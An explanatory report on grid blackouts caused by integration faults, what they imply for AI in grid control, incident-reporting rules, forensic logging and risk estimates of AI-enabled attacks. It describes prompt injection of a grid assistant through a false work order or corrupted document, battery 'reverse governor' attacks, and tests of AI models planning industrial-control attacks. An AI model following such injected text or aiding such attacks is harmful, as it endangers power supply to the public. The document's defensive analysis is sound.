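A wrong phase label can lead a safety gate to approve a harmful request even though the gate, the meters and the network twin all work as designed. This is an integration fault, a failure in the connections between components, data and records. Integration faults contributed to two large blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Britain in 2019. Neither involved an attack or, so far as the official reports show, any AI. But AI used in grid control would depend on the same kinds of records, alarms and control settings.

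### An outdated record and a silent alarm in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with an estimated 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional organisation, MISO, monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours as their reliability coordinator. FirstEnergy and MISO both had software that should have warned them of the danger, but both lost the use of it that afternoon for unrelated reasons.

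MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 its results stopped fitting the measurements, because a line had gone out of service and the estimator's model still showed it in service. Nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated that line's status. An analyst switched off the five-minute trigger to work on the problem, corrected the record and had a good result by 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

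MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then a second line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped. It was in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's estimator either, so the estimator failed again. An engineer suspected that line at 15:09, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service, and about 20 minutes passed before anyone phoned the neighbouring coordinator to check. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the grid began to collapse. The loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on power flows around FirstEnergy and mattered only because MISO's software lacked the link to its status.

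FirstEnergy's failure was harder to notice. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the energy management system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations, but operators received no more alarms. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself, so the lack of alarms looked like normal operation.

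The backup system then spread the fault. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a standby server, as designed. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the standby server failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took up to 59 seconds. Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw that every process was running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not check with the control room, and the operators did not tell them about the alarms until 15:42.

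Meanwhile, three major lines hit overgrown trees and failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility had phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report that one of the three had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and its operator dismissed the report. When the first line failed, MISO's computers received the signal that the line's breakers had opened, but the software did not identify this as the loss of a line, and MISO learned of the loss only that evening.

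By 15:46, disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way to prevent the blackout, and it may already have been too late. Nobody tried this, another major line failed at 16:06, and the collapse spread across the region.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators found no sign of terrorism or deliberate tampering. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and objects to blaming a failed alarm processor or a tree. The record supports this. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, and the company did not routinely study whether its grid could survive the loss of another line. The stalled program did so much harm because FirstEnergy had no other routine way to notice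 that its lines were failing.

### Controllers that work alone but not together

The British blackout began with a different type of fault, in which a control system's own corrections made an electrical disturbance worse. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose N solar plants measure the same voltage, and at each step each plant corrects a fraction g of the error it measures. If the error is eₖ at one step, at the next it is

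eₖ₊₁ = (1 − N·g) · eₖ

If g is 0.6, one plant alone reduces a 2% error to 0.8%, then to 0.32%. Three plants overshoot to −1.6%, then swing back to 1.3%, and settle slowly. Four plants turn the 2% error into −2.8%, then 3.9%, and the swings grow until protective equipment disconnects something. All four plants have the same setting, and each would pass a test on its own.

Late data can have the same effect with a single plant. With g equal to 1 and fresh readings, the plant removes the whole error in one step. If each reading arrives one step late, the rule becomes eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − eₖ₋₁, and a 2% error cycles through 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0 indefinitely. A check for implausible values would pass all of these readings, because each was correct one step earlier. Missing data can look just as normal if the software repeats the last value it received. After FirstEnergy's servers failed in 2003, the pens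 on its chart recorders kept drawing a flat line at the last valid measurement, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

The grid also affects whether a setting works. A weak grid has few strong lines or large generators nearby, so the same correction moves the voltage further. A setting that was stable may therefore cause the voltage to oscillate when a storm or maintenance takes a line out of service.

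### A lightning strike in Britain

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are routine, and relays cleared the fault in under 80 milliseconds, but about a million customers lost power. The largest single loss of generation came from Ørsted's offshore wind farm, Hornsea 1.

The wind farm responded correctly at first. According to Ørsted, quoted by the energy blog Watt-Logic (2019), it injected reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage, and brought the voltage back to normal. But over the next few hundred milliseconds, its control system set off an electrical oscillation that did not die away.

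National Grid ESO, Britain's system operator at the time, published the rest of Ørsted's account in its *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Voltage in one section of the wind farm fell to about 20 kilovolts while the turbines' controls worked to maintain full power. Power is proportional to voltage times current, so a turbine that holds its power constant while its voltage drops by 40% must raise its current by 67%. The turbines' protection responded to the excess current and cut their output within 107 milliseconds. This prevented damage to the turbines but removed 737 megawatts from the grid just as it was losing other generators.

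The table follows the sequence in Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the energy regulator's investigation.

| Time after the strike | What happened | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Within about 1 second | Small local generators (150 MW) tripped, Hornsea fell from 799 to 62 MW, and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station (244 MW) shut down | More than 1,130 MW |
| Moments later | The rapid fall in frequency tripped another 350–430 MW of small generators | About 1,500 MW |
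| 25 seconds | Reserves halted the fall at 49.1 hertz | About 1,500 MW |
| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford (210 MW) shut down, and about 200 MW more was lost at 49 hertz | At least 1,990 MW |
| Shortly afterwards | Frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment disconnected 892 MW of demand | Not fully known |

The last step should have reduced the load on the transmission grid by 892 megawatts, but it reduced it by only about 350. Ofgem concludes that small generators stopped supplying roughly 550 megawatts at the same time, for reasons it could not establish. Neither the system operator nor the local network companies monitored those generators in real time. Power returned to all 1.15 million affected customers within 45 minutes.

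The small generators show how a shared setting can multiply a fault. Many have protection that disconnects them if they seem to have become isolated from the main grid, and on some older ones it trips whenever the frequency changes faster than 0.125 hertz per second. By the earlier formula for falling frequency, losing 1,130 megawatts makes the frequency fall faster than this if the grid's spinning machines store less than 226 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The setting does little harm on a few generators, but when generators supplying hundreds of megawatts share it, disconnecting them deepens the shortage that triggered it. Losing another 400 megawatts makes the frequency fall about a third faster.

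Trains had a similar problem. About 60 trains of two related types shut down when the frequency stayed below 49 hertz for 16 seconds, according to the train operator's account in the National Grid ESO appendices. Drivers restarted 27 of them. But a recent software version no longer let drivers clear one kind of lockout, so around 30 trains (22 by Ofgem's count) had to wait for a technician with a laptop. The railways cancelled 371 services. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a review by a committee of government, regulator and industry, attributes the wider disruption to automatic safety systems of this kind and to problems with backup supplies.

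Britain's operating standard requires enough reserve to cover one failure at a time, and the largest that day would have been 1,000 megawatts. National Grid ESO treats the losses at Hornsea, Little Barford and the first small generators as three separate events that coincided, and so outside the standard. Although they had separate connections to the grid, the same lightning strike triggered all three, and the reserve was too small to cover them together.

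Equipment still trips together in this way. In Virginia, a fault on one line caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand to drop off at once, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). This happened because the data centres' electrical equipment was sensitive to voltage, not because any AI running on their computers malfunctioned. Texas RE also found 12 incidents in Texas in 2025 in which large loads responded to grid disturbances, all below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

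Some cascades are too fast for any operator, with or without an AI adviser. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, describes one in *Technical Session November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026). On 13 November 2025, the planned outage of one line in Wyoming began a cascade that removed 4.5 gigawatts of generation in under six seconds. Several factors contributed. The official report, WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), found that about 250,000 customers lost power, some for up to nine and a half hours.

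### How often control rooms lose their view of the grid

FirstEnergy's operators worked without alarms for almost two hours before the collapse. Control-room software outages nearly that long are fairly common. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures of energy management systems in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the number has trended downward since 2020. In 27 of the 42, a company completely lost its ability to monitor or control its part of the grid. From 2020 to 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes.

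None of the 2024 failures cut power to any customer or disconnected a line or generator. NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time over the five years, or all but about 42 minutes a year. Operators losing their view of the grid rarely does harm, because the grid is usually in good condition and they usually know what they have lost. In Ohio, the lines were failing and the operators did not know that their alarms had stopped. Availability does not measure how often those two problems coincide, and heat or storms could make them coincide more often than chance would.

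Software was the leading cause of these outages, followed by communications and maintenance. In 2024, companies lost their state estimator or their simulations of possible failures in ten cases, most of them because of problems in their models of neighbouring networks, as happened to MISO in 2003. Utilities have enlarged these models to detect trouble beyond their own borders. A larger model should give earlier warning, but it has more records that others must keep up to date.

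Other failures had more ordinary causes. In some cases, operators in one control centre were using computers in another and lost both monitoring and control when the link between them failed, once because a software licence had expired. One company lost its whole view of the grid after replacing a broken clock and misconfiguring the new one. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a case in which a failed link left two servers each acting as the main one, with databases that no longer matched, and the system needed a full restart. RTO Insider's *Lessons Learned* reports that antivirus software made one utility's energy management system unusable. Switching to a backup also remains a weak point, and NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) lists a SCADA failover event among its topics.

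Protection relays have a similar problem. Of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved a relay that operated wrongly or failed to operate. Incorrect settings caused 26% of all such relay errors that year.

NERC sorts outages of energy management systems into software, communications, facilities and maintenance, with no category for AI. If a machine-learning model inside one of these systems caused an outage, NERC would probably record it as a software failure.

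### What carries over to AI

Some of these mechanisms would affect AI directly because it would use the same data. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) notes that losing awareness of the grid impairs existing automatic control systems as well as staff. Other mechanisms depend on how a learned controller behaves, and for those the accidents are only a guide to what to look for.

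| Mechanism | Seen in | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | MISO's estimator, 2003 | Yes, for any AI that uses the state estimate or a network twin |
| Late or missing data | FirstEnergy's frozen charts, 2003 | Yes, if the AI uses the same data feed; the harm depends on the controller |
| Alarm that fails silently | FirstEnergy, 2003 | Yes, for an assistant that relies on the alarm list |
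| Control action that amplifies a disturbance | Hornsea, 2019 | Inferred for learned controllers |
| Setting that fails in unusual conditions | Small generators and trains, 2019 | Inferred for trained rules and shared updates |

AI could make an outdated record harder to notice. MISO's conventional estimator produced a result that plainly didn't fit, which led an analyst to investigate. A neural network that estimates the grid's state, like the one from EPRI, produces an estimate whatever its inputs, so it might give plausible results for a grid configuration that is out of date.

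Teams of language-model agents could pass errors to one another, much as FirstEnergy's standby server took over a stalled program. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that an agent's errors can build up over repeated steps, and that small errors in one agent's output can spread to others. They present this as a general property of such systems, not as a measurement from a grid.

AI might also have helped in 2003. FirstEnergy's measurements were mostly correct throughout, and a program that compared them with what the neighbour reported by phone could have found the discrepancy in seconds. The Claude models in Xia's tests made a similar comparison without being told to. But an assistant that read only the alarm list would have known no more than the operators did.

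The number of identical controllers matters at least as much as the quality of each one. If a supplier sent a flawed update to thousands of batteries with the same learned controller, they might all respond badly to the same disturbance, as the trains did when the frequency fell. No accident described here involved such an update to AI, but ordinary software has already caused many identical machines to respond badly at once. Texas RE has rated AI a moderate risk.

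An attacker could try to trigger an integration fault, for example by withholding one line's status on a hot afternoon. That would probably take less access than falsifying dozens of matched readings. But the accidents don't show that it would work. The 2003 blackout needed two independent software failures, the loss of a large generating unit and three tree contacts, all within about four hours. At Hornsea, even the owner did not expect the wind farm to respond as it did. An attacker would have to find a weakness the operator had missed, then create or wait for the right conditions. Investigators would also have to determine whether the resulting failure was an attack or an accident.

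### Why testing misses rare failures

Hornsea had passed its tests up to that point. Ørsted had modelled and tested each stage of the wind farm against the grid's technical rules and had considered whether it might oscillate. However, according to National Grid ESO, voltage-control tests at full capacity were still outstanding, and the section that Ørsted describes was at full output when the lightning struck. Those tests might still have missed the fault, because they would not necessarily have reproduced a lightning strike. Ten minutes before the strike, a 2% change in voltage had made the wind farm oscillate briefly before settling, but Ørsted identified this warning only during the investigation. The day after the blackout, the company installed a software update to stabilise the control system, which it had agreed on with the manufacturer before the blackout.

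A controller can pass a long series of tests and still fail on rare occasions. The 3/n limit used earlier for attack records also applies to tests, so after 1,000 independent decisions without a failure, a controller's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, about 315 of which would fail at that rate. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a year would require about 315,000 decisions without a failure, which would take three years at one decision every five minutes.

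Real decisions are not independent, which usually weakens the evidence. A thousand consecutive decisions, one every five minutes, take about three and a half days. The grid changes little between decisions, so most of them repeat a test that the controller has already passed. If each day's weather and demand count as one new trial, the run contains about four trials. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials, and the exact upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is failure on 53% of days.

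Failures also come in clusters. The 3/n limit is the same whether the 315 failures a year are isolated mistakes, each corrected five minutes later, or one unbroken stretch of 26 hours in which the controller makes the wrong choice every time. The unbroken stretch would be far more dangerous.

Choosing test cases at random from a whole year avoids repetition but can miss rare conditions. Suppose a controller always fails when high wind occurs while a particular line is out of service, but works perfectly otherwise. If that combination occurs 0.1% of the time, a thousand random test cases have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. The controller would then pass with a perfect score despite failing for about nine hours a year.

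Running many copies of the same software helps less than it seems to, because a thousand inverters on the same calm day test it under only one set of conditions. A simulation in which every reading arrives on time and every record is correct tests the controller but not its connections to other systems. FirstEnergy's standby server would have passed an ordinary failover test, because it took over as designed. To reveal the fault, the test would have had to start with a program that had already stalled.

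Engineers can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If the controller in the example passed 1,000 independent tests, all with high wind and the missing line, its failure rate in that condition would be at most 0.3%. The condition covers only about 105 decisions a year, so the limit becomes about 0.3 failures a year instead of 315. Engineers can test connections the same way, by delaying readings, freezing an alarm program or leaving a disconnected line marked as in service. These tests cover only the conditions someone thinks to include, and they must reproduce them closely enough to trigger the fault. Ørsted had thought of oscillations, but its tests still did not reveal how the wind farm would respond to a fault on the grid.

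## What goes unreported and how risk estimates fill the gap

Where testing is inadequate, engineers have to learn from failures on real grids. Governments require power companies to report many of these failures, but the reports rarely show whether AI was involved. Researchers and security companies have tried to make up for the missing data with risk estimates, some of them alarming.

### What US companies must report

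In the United States, power companies report emergencies on Form DOE-417, the Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. The deadline depends on the event:

- One hour for a cyberattack that interrupts operations, an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes, or an emergency disconnection of at least 100 megawatts.
- Six hours for a cyber event that could affect reliability, or when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour.
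- The end of the next calendar day after a company determines that someone tried to break into a high- or medium-impact system.
- The end of the next business day, or 24 hours if that is later, when a control centre completely loses its ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes.

A full report is due within 72 hours. For cyber events, it must describe the functional impact, the attacker's route and how far the intrusion got. The form, which is valid until 31 May 2027, has no question about AI. Its list of causes includes equipment failure, weather and operator action, but not faulty software, so a company would probably report a learned controller's malfunction under "other".

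The Department of Energy's *DOE417 Form Instructions* define a cyber event as a disruption caused by unauthorised access to computers or communications. That definition fits a stolen password better than prompt injection. An attacker could email a false work order to an inbox that a language-model assistant reads without, on a plain reading, gaining unauthorised access to anything. If an operator then follows the assistant's advice, the company could truthfully report the cause as operator action.

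Utilities, grid operators and some large generators must file reports. The instructions don't mention aggregators. A separate test covers the loss of solar, wind or battery plants, but only if at least 500 megawatts is lost at a common connection point. Losing 600 megawatts of batteries spread over hundreds of sites wouldn't meet that test, although the loss would still have to be reported if enough customers lost power.

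NERC's standard CIP-008 sets a similar duty for high- and medium-impact systems. Companies must report a successful compromise within one hour and an attempt by the end of the next day, but each company writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2020) announced changes to the Department of Energy's form that let companies meet both duties with one filing. According to *The Battery on Your Grid Is a Computer*, an article by the security vendor Insane Cyber, batteries on local distribution lines mostly fall outside CIP, and the current effort to register more solar, wind and battery plants does not extend to those lines either.

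### What the public can see

The first part of Form DOE-417, which is mostly public, gives the time, area, megawatts, number of customers and ticked causes, though a company may be able to keep its name hidden after a cyber event. The narrative is the only natural place to explain what an AI did, and it stays confidential as far as freedom-of-information exemptions allow. *Comments of E&E News on Department of Energy Proposed Rulemaking* (Zaneski, 2018) responded to a plan to shield the whole form from disclosure. The Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (DOE-417)* provides annual summaries, but a researcher searching them for AI would find only broad categories.

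Even the counts are hard to interpret. Control Global's *NERC cybersecurity incident reporting is obscuring the truth* (2023) found that companies' filings with the Department of Energy didn't match what NERC told FERC. The article treats this as a failure of reporting, but some of the mismatch could arise because the department also collects cyber events that fall outside NERC's definition of a reportable incident.

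### How European rules differ

The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large energy companies, and it names aggregators and storage operators. After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption to the company's service or considerable damage to others. The early warning must indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act, but the directive doesn't require the company to mention AI. Reports go to national authorities, which send the EU's cybersecurity agency anonymised summaries every three months.

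Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act makes the involvement of AI the trigger for the duty to report. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty was originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for grid AI to December 2027 at the latest.

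Several conditions narrow the duty to report. Grid AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component, which the Act's preamble describes as something that protects infrastructure or people but isn't necessary for the system to function. A demand forecaster probably doesn't qualify, and a learned controller that runs a battery may not either, since the battery can't work without a controller. The disruption must also be irreversible, so a blackout like Britain's in 2019, which ended within 45 minutes, might not count. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If regulators treat NIS2 as equivalent, a utility that builds its own controller could report the controller's failure without mentioning AI.

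| Rule | Who reports | Shortest deadline | Attempts and near misses | Must the report mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form DOE-417 | Utilities, grid operators, some generators | 1 hour | Attempts on high- and medium-impact systems | No |
| CIP-008 | Companies with high- or medium-impact systems | 1 hour | Attempts, as each company defines them | No |
| NIS2 | Medium and large energy companies, including aggregators | 24 hours | Near misses, voluntarily | No |
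| AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | 2 days for infrastructure | None | Yes |

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because something stopped it or conditions were favourable. In aviation, reports of near misses reveal dangers long before an aircraft crashes. The US electricity rules come closest to this kind of reporting, but they cover only attempted break-ins to protected systems. NIS2 defines near misses but lets companies decide whether to report them.

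The most informative near misses involving AI would be commands that a safety gate blocked. If an attacker misled a learned controller and the gate stopped its command, no customer would lose power and no equipment would fail. The company would have nothing to report under any of these rules unless it also found an intrusion. A bad recommendation that an alert operator ignored would leave even less evidence.

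Some near misses do become public. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), a survey of attacks on industrial equipment published by a security vendor and a trade site, includes a section on notable incidents and near misses. But such surveys depend on what companies choose to disclose. The turbine at the smaller Polish heat and power plant stopped, yet the incident nearly went unrecorded because staff blamed a contractor.

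### Why an attack on batteries can look like bad tuning

Even a company that wants to report an attack may not recognise one. Grid batteries earn money by absorbing power when the frequency is high and releasing it when the frequency is low. In Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (September 2026), Rafael Narezzi, who runs the London energy security consultancy Centrii, points out that a battery can flip from full charge to full discharge in under a second as part of its normal work. On this view, operators can't tell from the size of a swing whether it is hostile.

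Narezzi suggests looking at the timing. A healthy battery pushes against a change in frequency, as a generator's governor does. An attacker would make it push the other way, which Narezzi calls a "reverse governor". Suppose the frequency swings around its normal value by Δf = A·sin(ωt), and a battery changes its output by

ΔP = −K·A·sin(ωt − φ)

where K is the strength of the response and φ is how far it lags behind. Averaged over a full swing, the product ΔP·Δf is −½·K·A²·cos φ. If this is negative, the battery calms the swing, and if it is positive, the battery feeds it. The sign changes when φ reaches 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle.

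An accidental delay can have the same effect. Before Spain's grid collapsed in April 2025, it oscillated at 0.63 hertz, or about 1.6 seconds per cycle. A correctly tuned battery whose readings arrived half a second late would lag by 113 degrees, more than a quarter of a cycle, and would strengthen an oscillation like that one. In 2019, the Hornsea 1 wind farm also made a disturbance worse with no attacker involved.

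Narezzi therefore also requires that several sites feed the oscillation at once, that they share only the platform that dispatches them, and that nobody has logged a change to their tuning. Together these conditions are better evidence of an attack, but a supplier's flawed software update could produce the same pattern if the supplier didn't record it properly.

A panel of 49 experts took eleven months to attribute the collapse in Spain to oscillations, voltage control and protection, and it found no cyberattack. The Spanish government had reported in June 2025 that it had found no sign of one, so Help Net Security overstates the difficulty when it presents the eleven months as the time needed to rule out an attack. The missing evidence is more worrying, because the owners of the power plants that tripped first had no recordings and investigators had to estimate what had set off the collapse.

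### What investigators would need to log

To tell a manipulated controller from a badly tuned one, investigators need to know what data the controller received and when, which version was running, what action it selected, and what command reached the equipment. They also need a measurement from a source the controller didn't use. They could then run the approved version on the saved inputs and check whether it selects the same action.

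| What the records show | Innocent explanation | Attack that looks the same | Further record that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings differ from an independent meter | Faulty sensor | False data injection | Access logs for the sensor and its communications link |
| Readings are correct but late | Congested or badly configured link | Deliberate delay | Network traffic |
| Readings are correct and on time; the approved version repeats the action | Bad tuning | Corrupted training data | Training data and its change history |
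| Readings are correct and on time; the approved version acts differently | Unrecorded update or manual command | Altered model file or stolen login | Command log showing who sent each instruction |

Corrupted training data would be the hardest to identify, because the controller would be doing what it had learned to do. Language models are also hard to investigate because they can answer the same input differently each time. Investigators would have to save all the text the model read and the results its tools returned, then rerun the model many times to see how often the harmful advice recurs.

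Recording a slower controller's inputs takes little storage. A controller that takes in 1,000 eight-byte readings every four seconds would produce about 63 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap disk. Batteries that respond in under a second need much faster recording, but companies could keep the fastest data only around disturbances. Many of the logs in Poland were deleted, so copies should be kept where neither the controller nor its remote users can delete them.

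Ownership of the command logs is a bigger problem. Narezzi says battery manufacturers and optimisers (the companies that trade a battery's output on the owner's behalf) hold them, not the grid operator. A dozen private companies might each hold part of the record. According to Brattle's *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (2025), contracts sometimes prevent a battery's owner from inspecting or monitoring its components. A grid operator that wants these records after a blackout would do well to secure the right to them beforehand.

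Investigators also need to know what to look for. Idaho National Laboratory's *Threat Hunt Guide for BESS Environments* (2026), a guide to finding intruders at battery sites, lists unscheduled commands and gaps in logging among the possible signs of an attack. According to Control Global, malicious battery incidents are hard to tell from accidental ones because forensic tools and training are lacking. An AI assistant would make the work harder. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical attack in which someone corrupts a document that a grid operator's assistant consults, so that the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The paper predicts slow diagnosis and confusion over whether the vendor or the operator is responsible. That confusion seems likely because the vendor would hold the model and the operator would hold the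 documents.

### GovAI's $100 billion attack

With so little data, researchers have to start from assumptions. Large attacks would be hard to hide, and the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI works backwards from $100 billion in damage to the size of blackout that would cause it. It estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, at a cost of $143 per person per day. GovAI says this would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

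GovAI's scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, amounts to 16.8 billion person-hours without power. Ukraine's 2015 blackout lasted several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If it lasted six hours for all 230,000 people affected, the total was about 1.4 million person-hours, and GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger.

GovAI then examined two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade of failures and keeping the grid down. It found that the main obstacle is coordinating different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, and it identified no single technical skill that AI would have to supply. The attackers in Poland hit about 30 sites in a day, so a state-linked group can reach the lower end of that range, but they didn't interrupt anyone's electricity, let alone for a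 week. Teams of AI agents might eventually provide the coordination.

The report concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. An AI that let unskilled attackers do this much damage would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside a war. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack much easier and a more useful threshold. It has no security product to sell, and although it benefits from interest in AI risk, its conclusion plays down the $100 billion scenario. The estimate also depends heavily on the $143 figure, since doubling the cost of each day without power would halve either the number of people or the time needed to reach the same damage.

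*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a smaller attack by a highly capable group on a large US utility. In this scenario, demand falls by 3 to 5 gigawatts and about a million customers lose power. That is closer in size to Britain's accidental blackout in 2019 than to GovAI's scenario, so real blackouts offer at least some evidence about what might follow.

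### Centrii's 92%

Centrii's *Industry analysis shows 92% probability of a major attack* gives the most dramatic estimate, a 92% chance of a major attack on UK battery storage within five years. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for uncertain inputs many times and counts how often an outcome occurs. Centrii ran 10,000 simulations across three levels of security. The probability falls to 78% if companies make gradual voluntary improvements, and to 61% if they must meet an international security standard, IEC 62443, and hold regular drills.

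According to Help Net Security, a major attack here means one that affects at least a million people by 2031. The simulation's inputs included assumed rates at which attackers compromise systems, a 15% yearly gain in attackers' abilities, and 25% to 35% yearly growth in battery storage. No such attack has happened, so nobody could have measured the compromise rates from past cases. Running the simulation 10,000 times reduces random error to about half a percentage point but does not correct wrong inputs.

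If major attacks arrive at a constant average rate, Centrii's 92.1% chance of at least one in five years means about 0.51 a year, or roughly one every two years. At a tenth of that rate, the five-year chance would be 22%. The clean record doesn't show which rate is more accurate, because even at Centrii's rate there would be a 36% chance of two years without an attack.

Centrii also appears to have reused the number for different grids. Its US press release gives the same 92% for Texas, although the two grids differ greatly in size and number of batteries. The release describes the underlying paper as peer-reviewed, but reviewers can check only the method, because nobody has observed the compromise rates.

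The physical part of the British scenario is easier to judge. Centrii says that 400 compromised battery units, about 29% of the fleet, could black out the whole country. Help Net Security puts the fleet at 6.8 gigawatts in roughly 1,400 units, so 400 units would have about 1.9 gigawatts. The August 2019 accident removed slightly more, at least 1.99 gigawatts of generation, and automatic equipment disconnected 1.15 million customers, far short of a blackout affecting 67 million people. An attacker could do more by switching the batteries from full discharge to full charge, a change of about 3.9 gigawatts, and could do so repeatedly. That might cause a much larger blackout, but whether it spread nationwide would depend on how the rest of the grid responded.

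Help Net Security found a more serious inconsistency. Centrii's report says an attacker would need 1,500 units in Texas, but it also estimates that 11 to 21 compromised units of 2 megawatts each could destabilise a regional grid, and it doesn't reconcile the two figures. The smaller figure is extrapolated from another team's study of a test network.

Centrii, which sells help with turning technical risks into financial figures, concludes that security spending pays for itself 5 to 25 times over. It gets that range by dividing £2–10 billion in damage by £400 million, the lowest estimate of the cost of securing the fleet. With the highest estimate, £1 billion, the low end of the range falls from 5 to 2. Both calculations assume that the attack is certain and that the spending prevents it. By Centrii's figures, the strictest measures lower the chance of an attack by about 31 percentage points.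 Counting one attack at most, that avoids £0.6–3.1 billion in expected damage, or between 0.6 and 8 times the spending. The spending may still be sensible, but the case for it is much weaker than Centrii claims.

Such models are generally sensitive to their assumptions. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulated an attack on New York's grid during a heatwave. Doubling the attacker's budget raised economic losses about tenfold, from $2 million to $21 million, and when transmission equipment was made more vulnerable, losses reached $120 million. Insurers have faced the same difficulty for longer. Fortune (2015) reported a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which an attack blacks out 93 million people. Lloyd's put the likelihood at 1 in 200, a standard benchmark in insurance. If that is a yearly chance, it comes to about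 2.5% over five years. This figure doesn't contradict Centrii's, because the Lloyd's blackout is far bigger than the one Centrii modelled, but neither figure comes from counting attacks.

### Frenos's attack plans

In an experiment, the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps towards a specific objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts.

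The other results are harder to explain. Three models that Frenos considered frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, below the best foreign open-weight model at 36.2%. The best US open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. Some models may have failed because they refused to help, so their scores would reflect their safeguards more than their abilities. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check this or repeat the test. Like Centrii, Frenos benefits commercially when utilities worry about attacks. One of its founders said a better set-up would have improved the models' performance, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could get from them.

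A plan is only part of an attack. The expected number of harmful attacks in a year is roughly

N × P(access) × P(plan) × P(execution) × P(harm)

where N is the number of attempts and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Frenos measured only P(plan), under laboratory conditions. Raising it from 30% to 90% would triple the number of harmful attacks if everything else stayed the same, but it doesn't reveal whether that means going from one attack to three or from one in a thousand years to three. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers had access, a workable plan and the means to carry it out, yet generation continued.

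The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more of the chain. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had seven models carry out attacks on simulated networks, including a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance kept improving as the models were given more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. AISI has no security product to sell, and a model has to do more than describe an attack to succeed. But the newest model tested dates from February 2026, and tests on simulated networks don't measure how often anyone attacks real ones.

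### What nobody has counted

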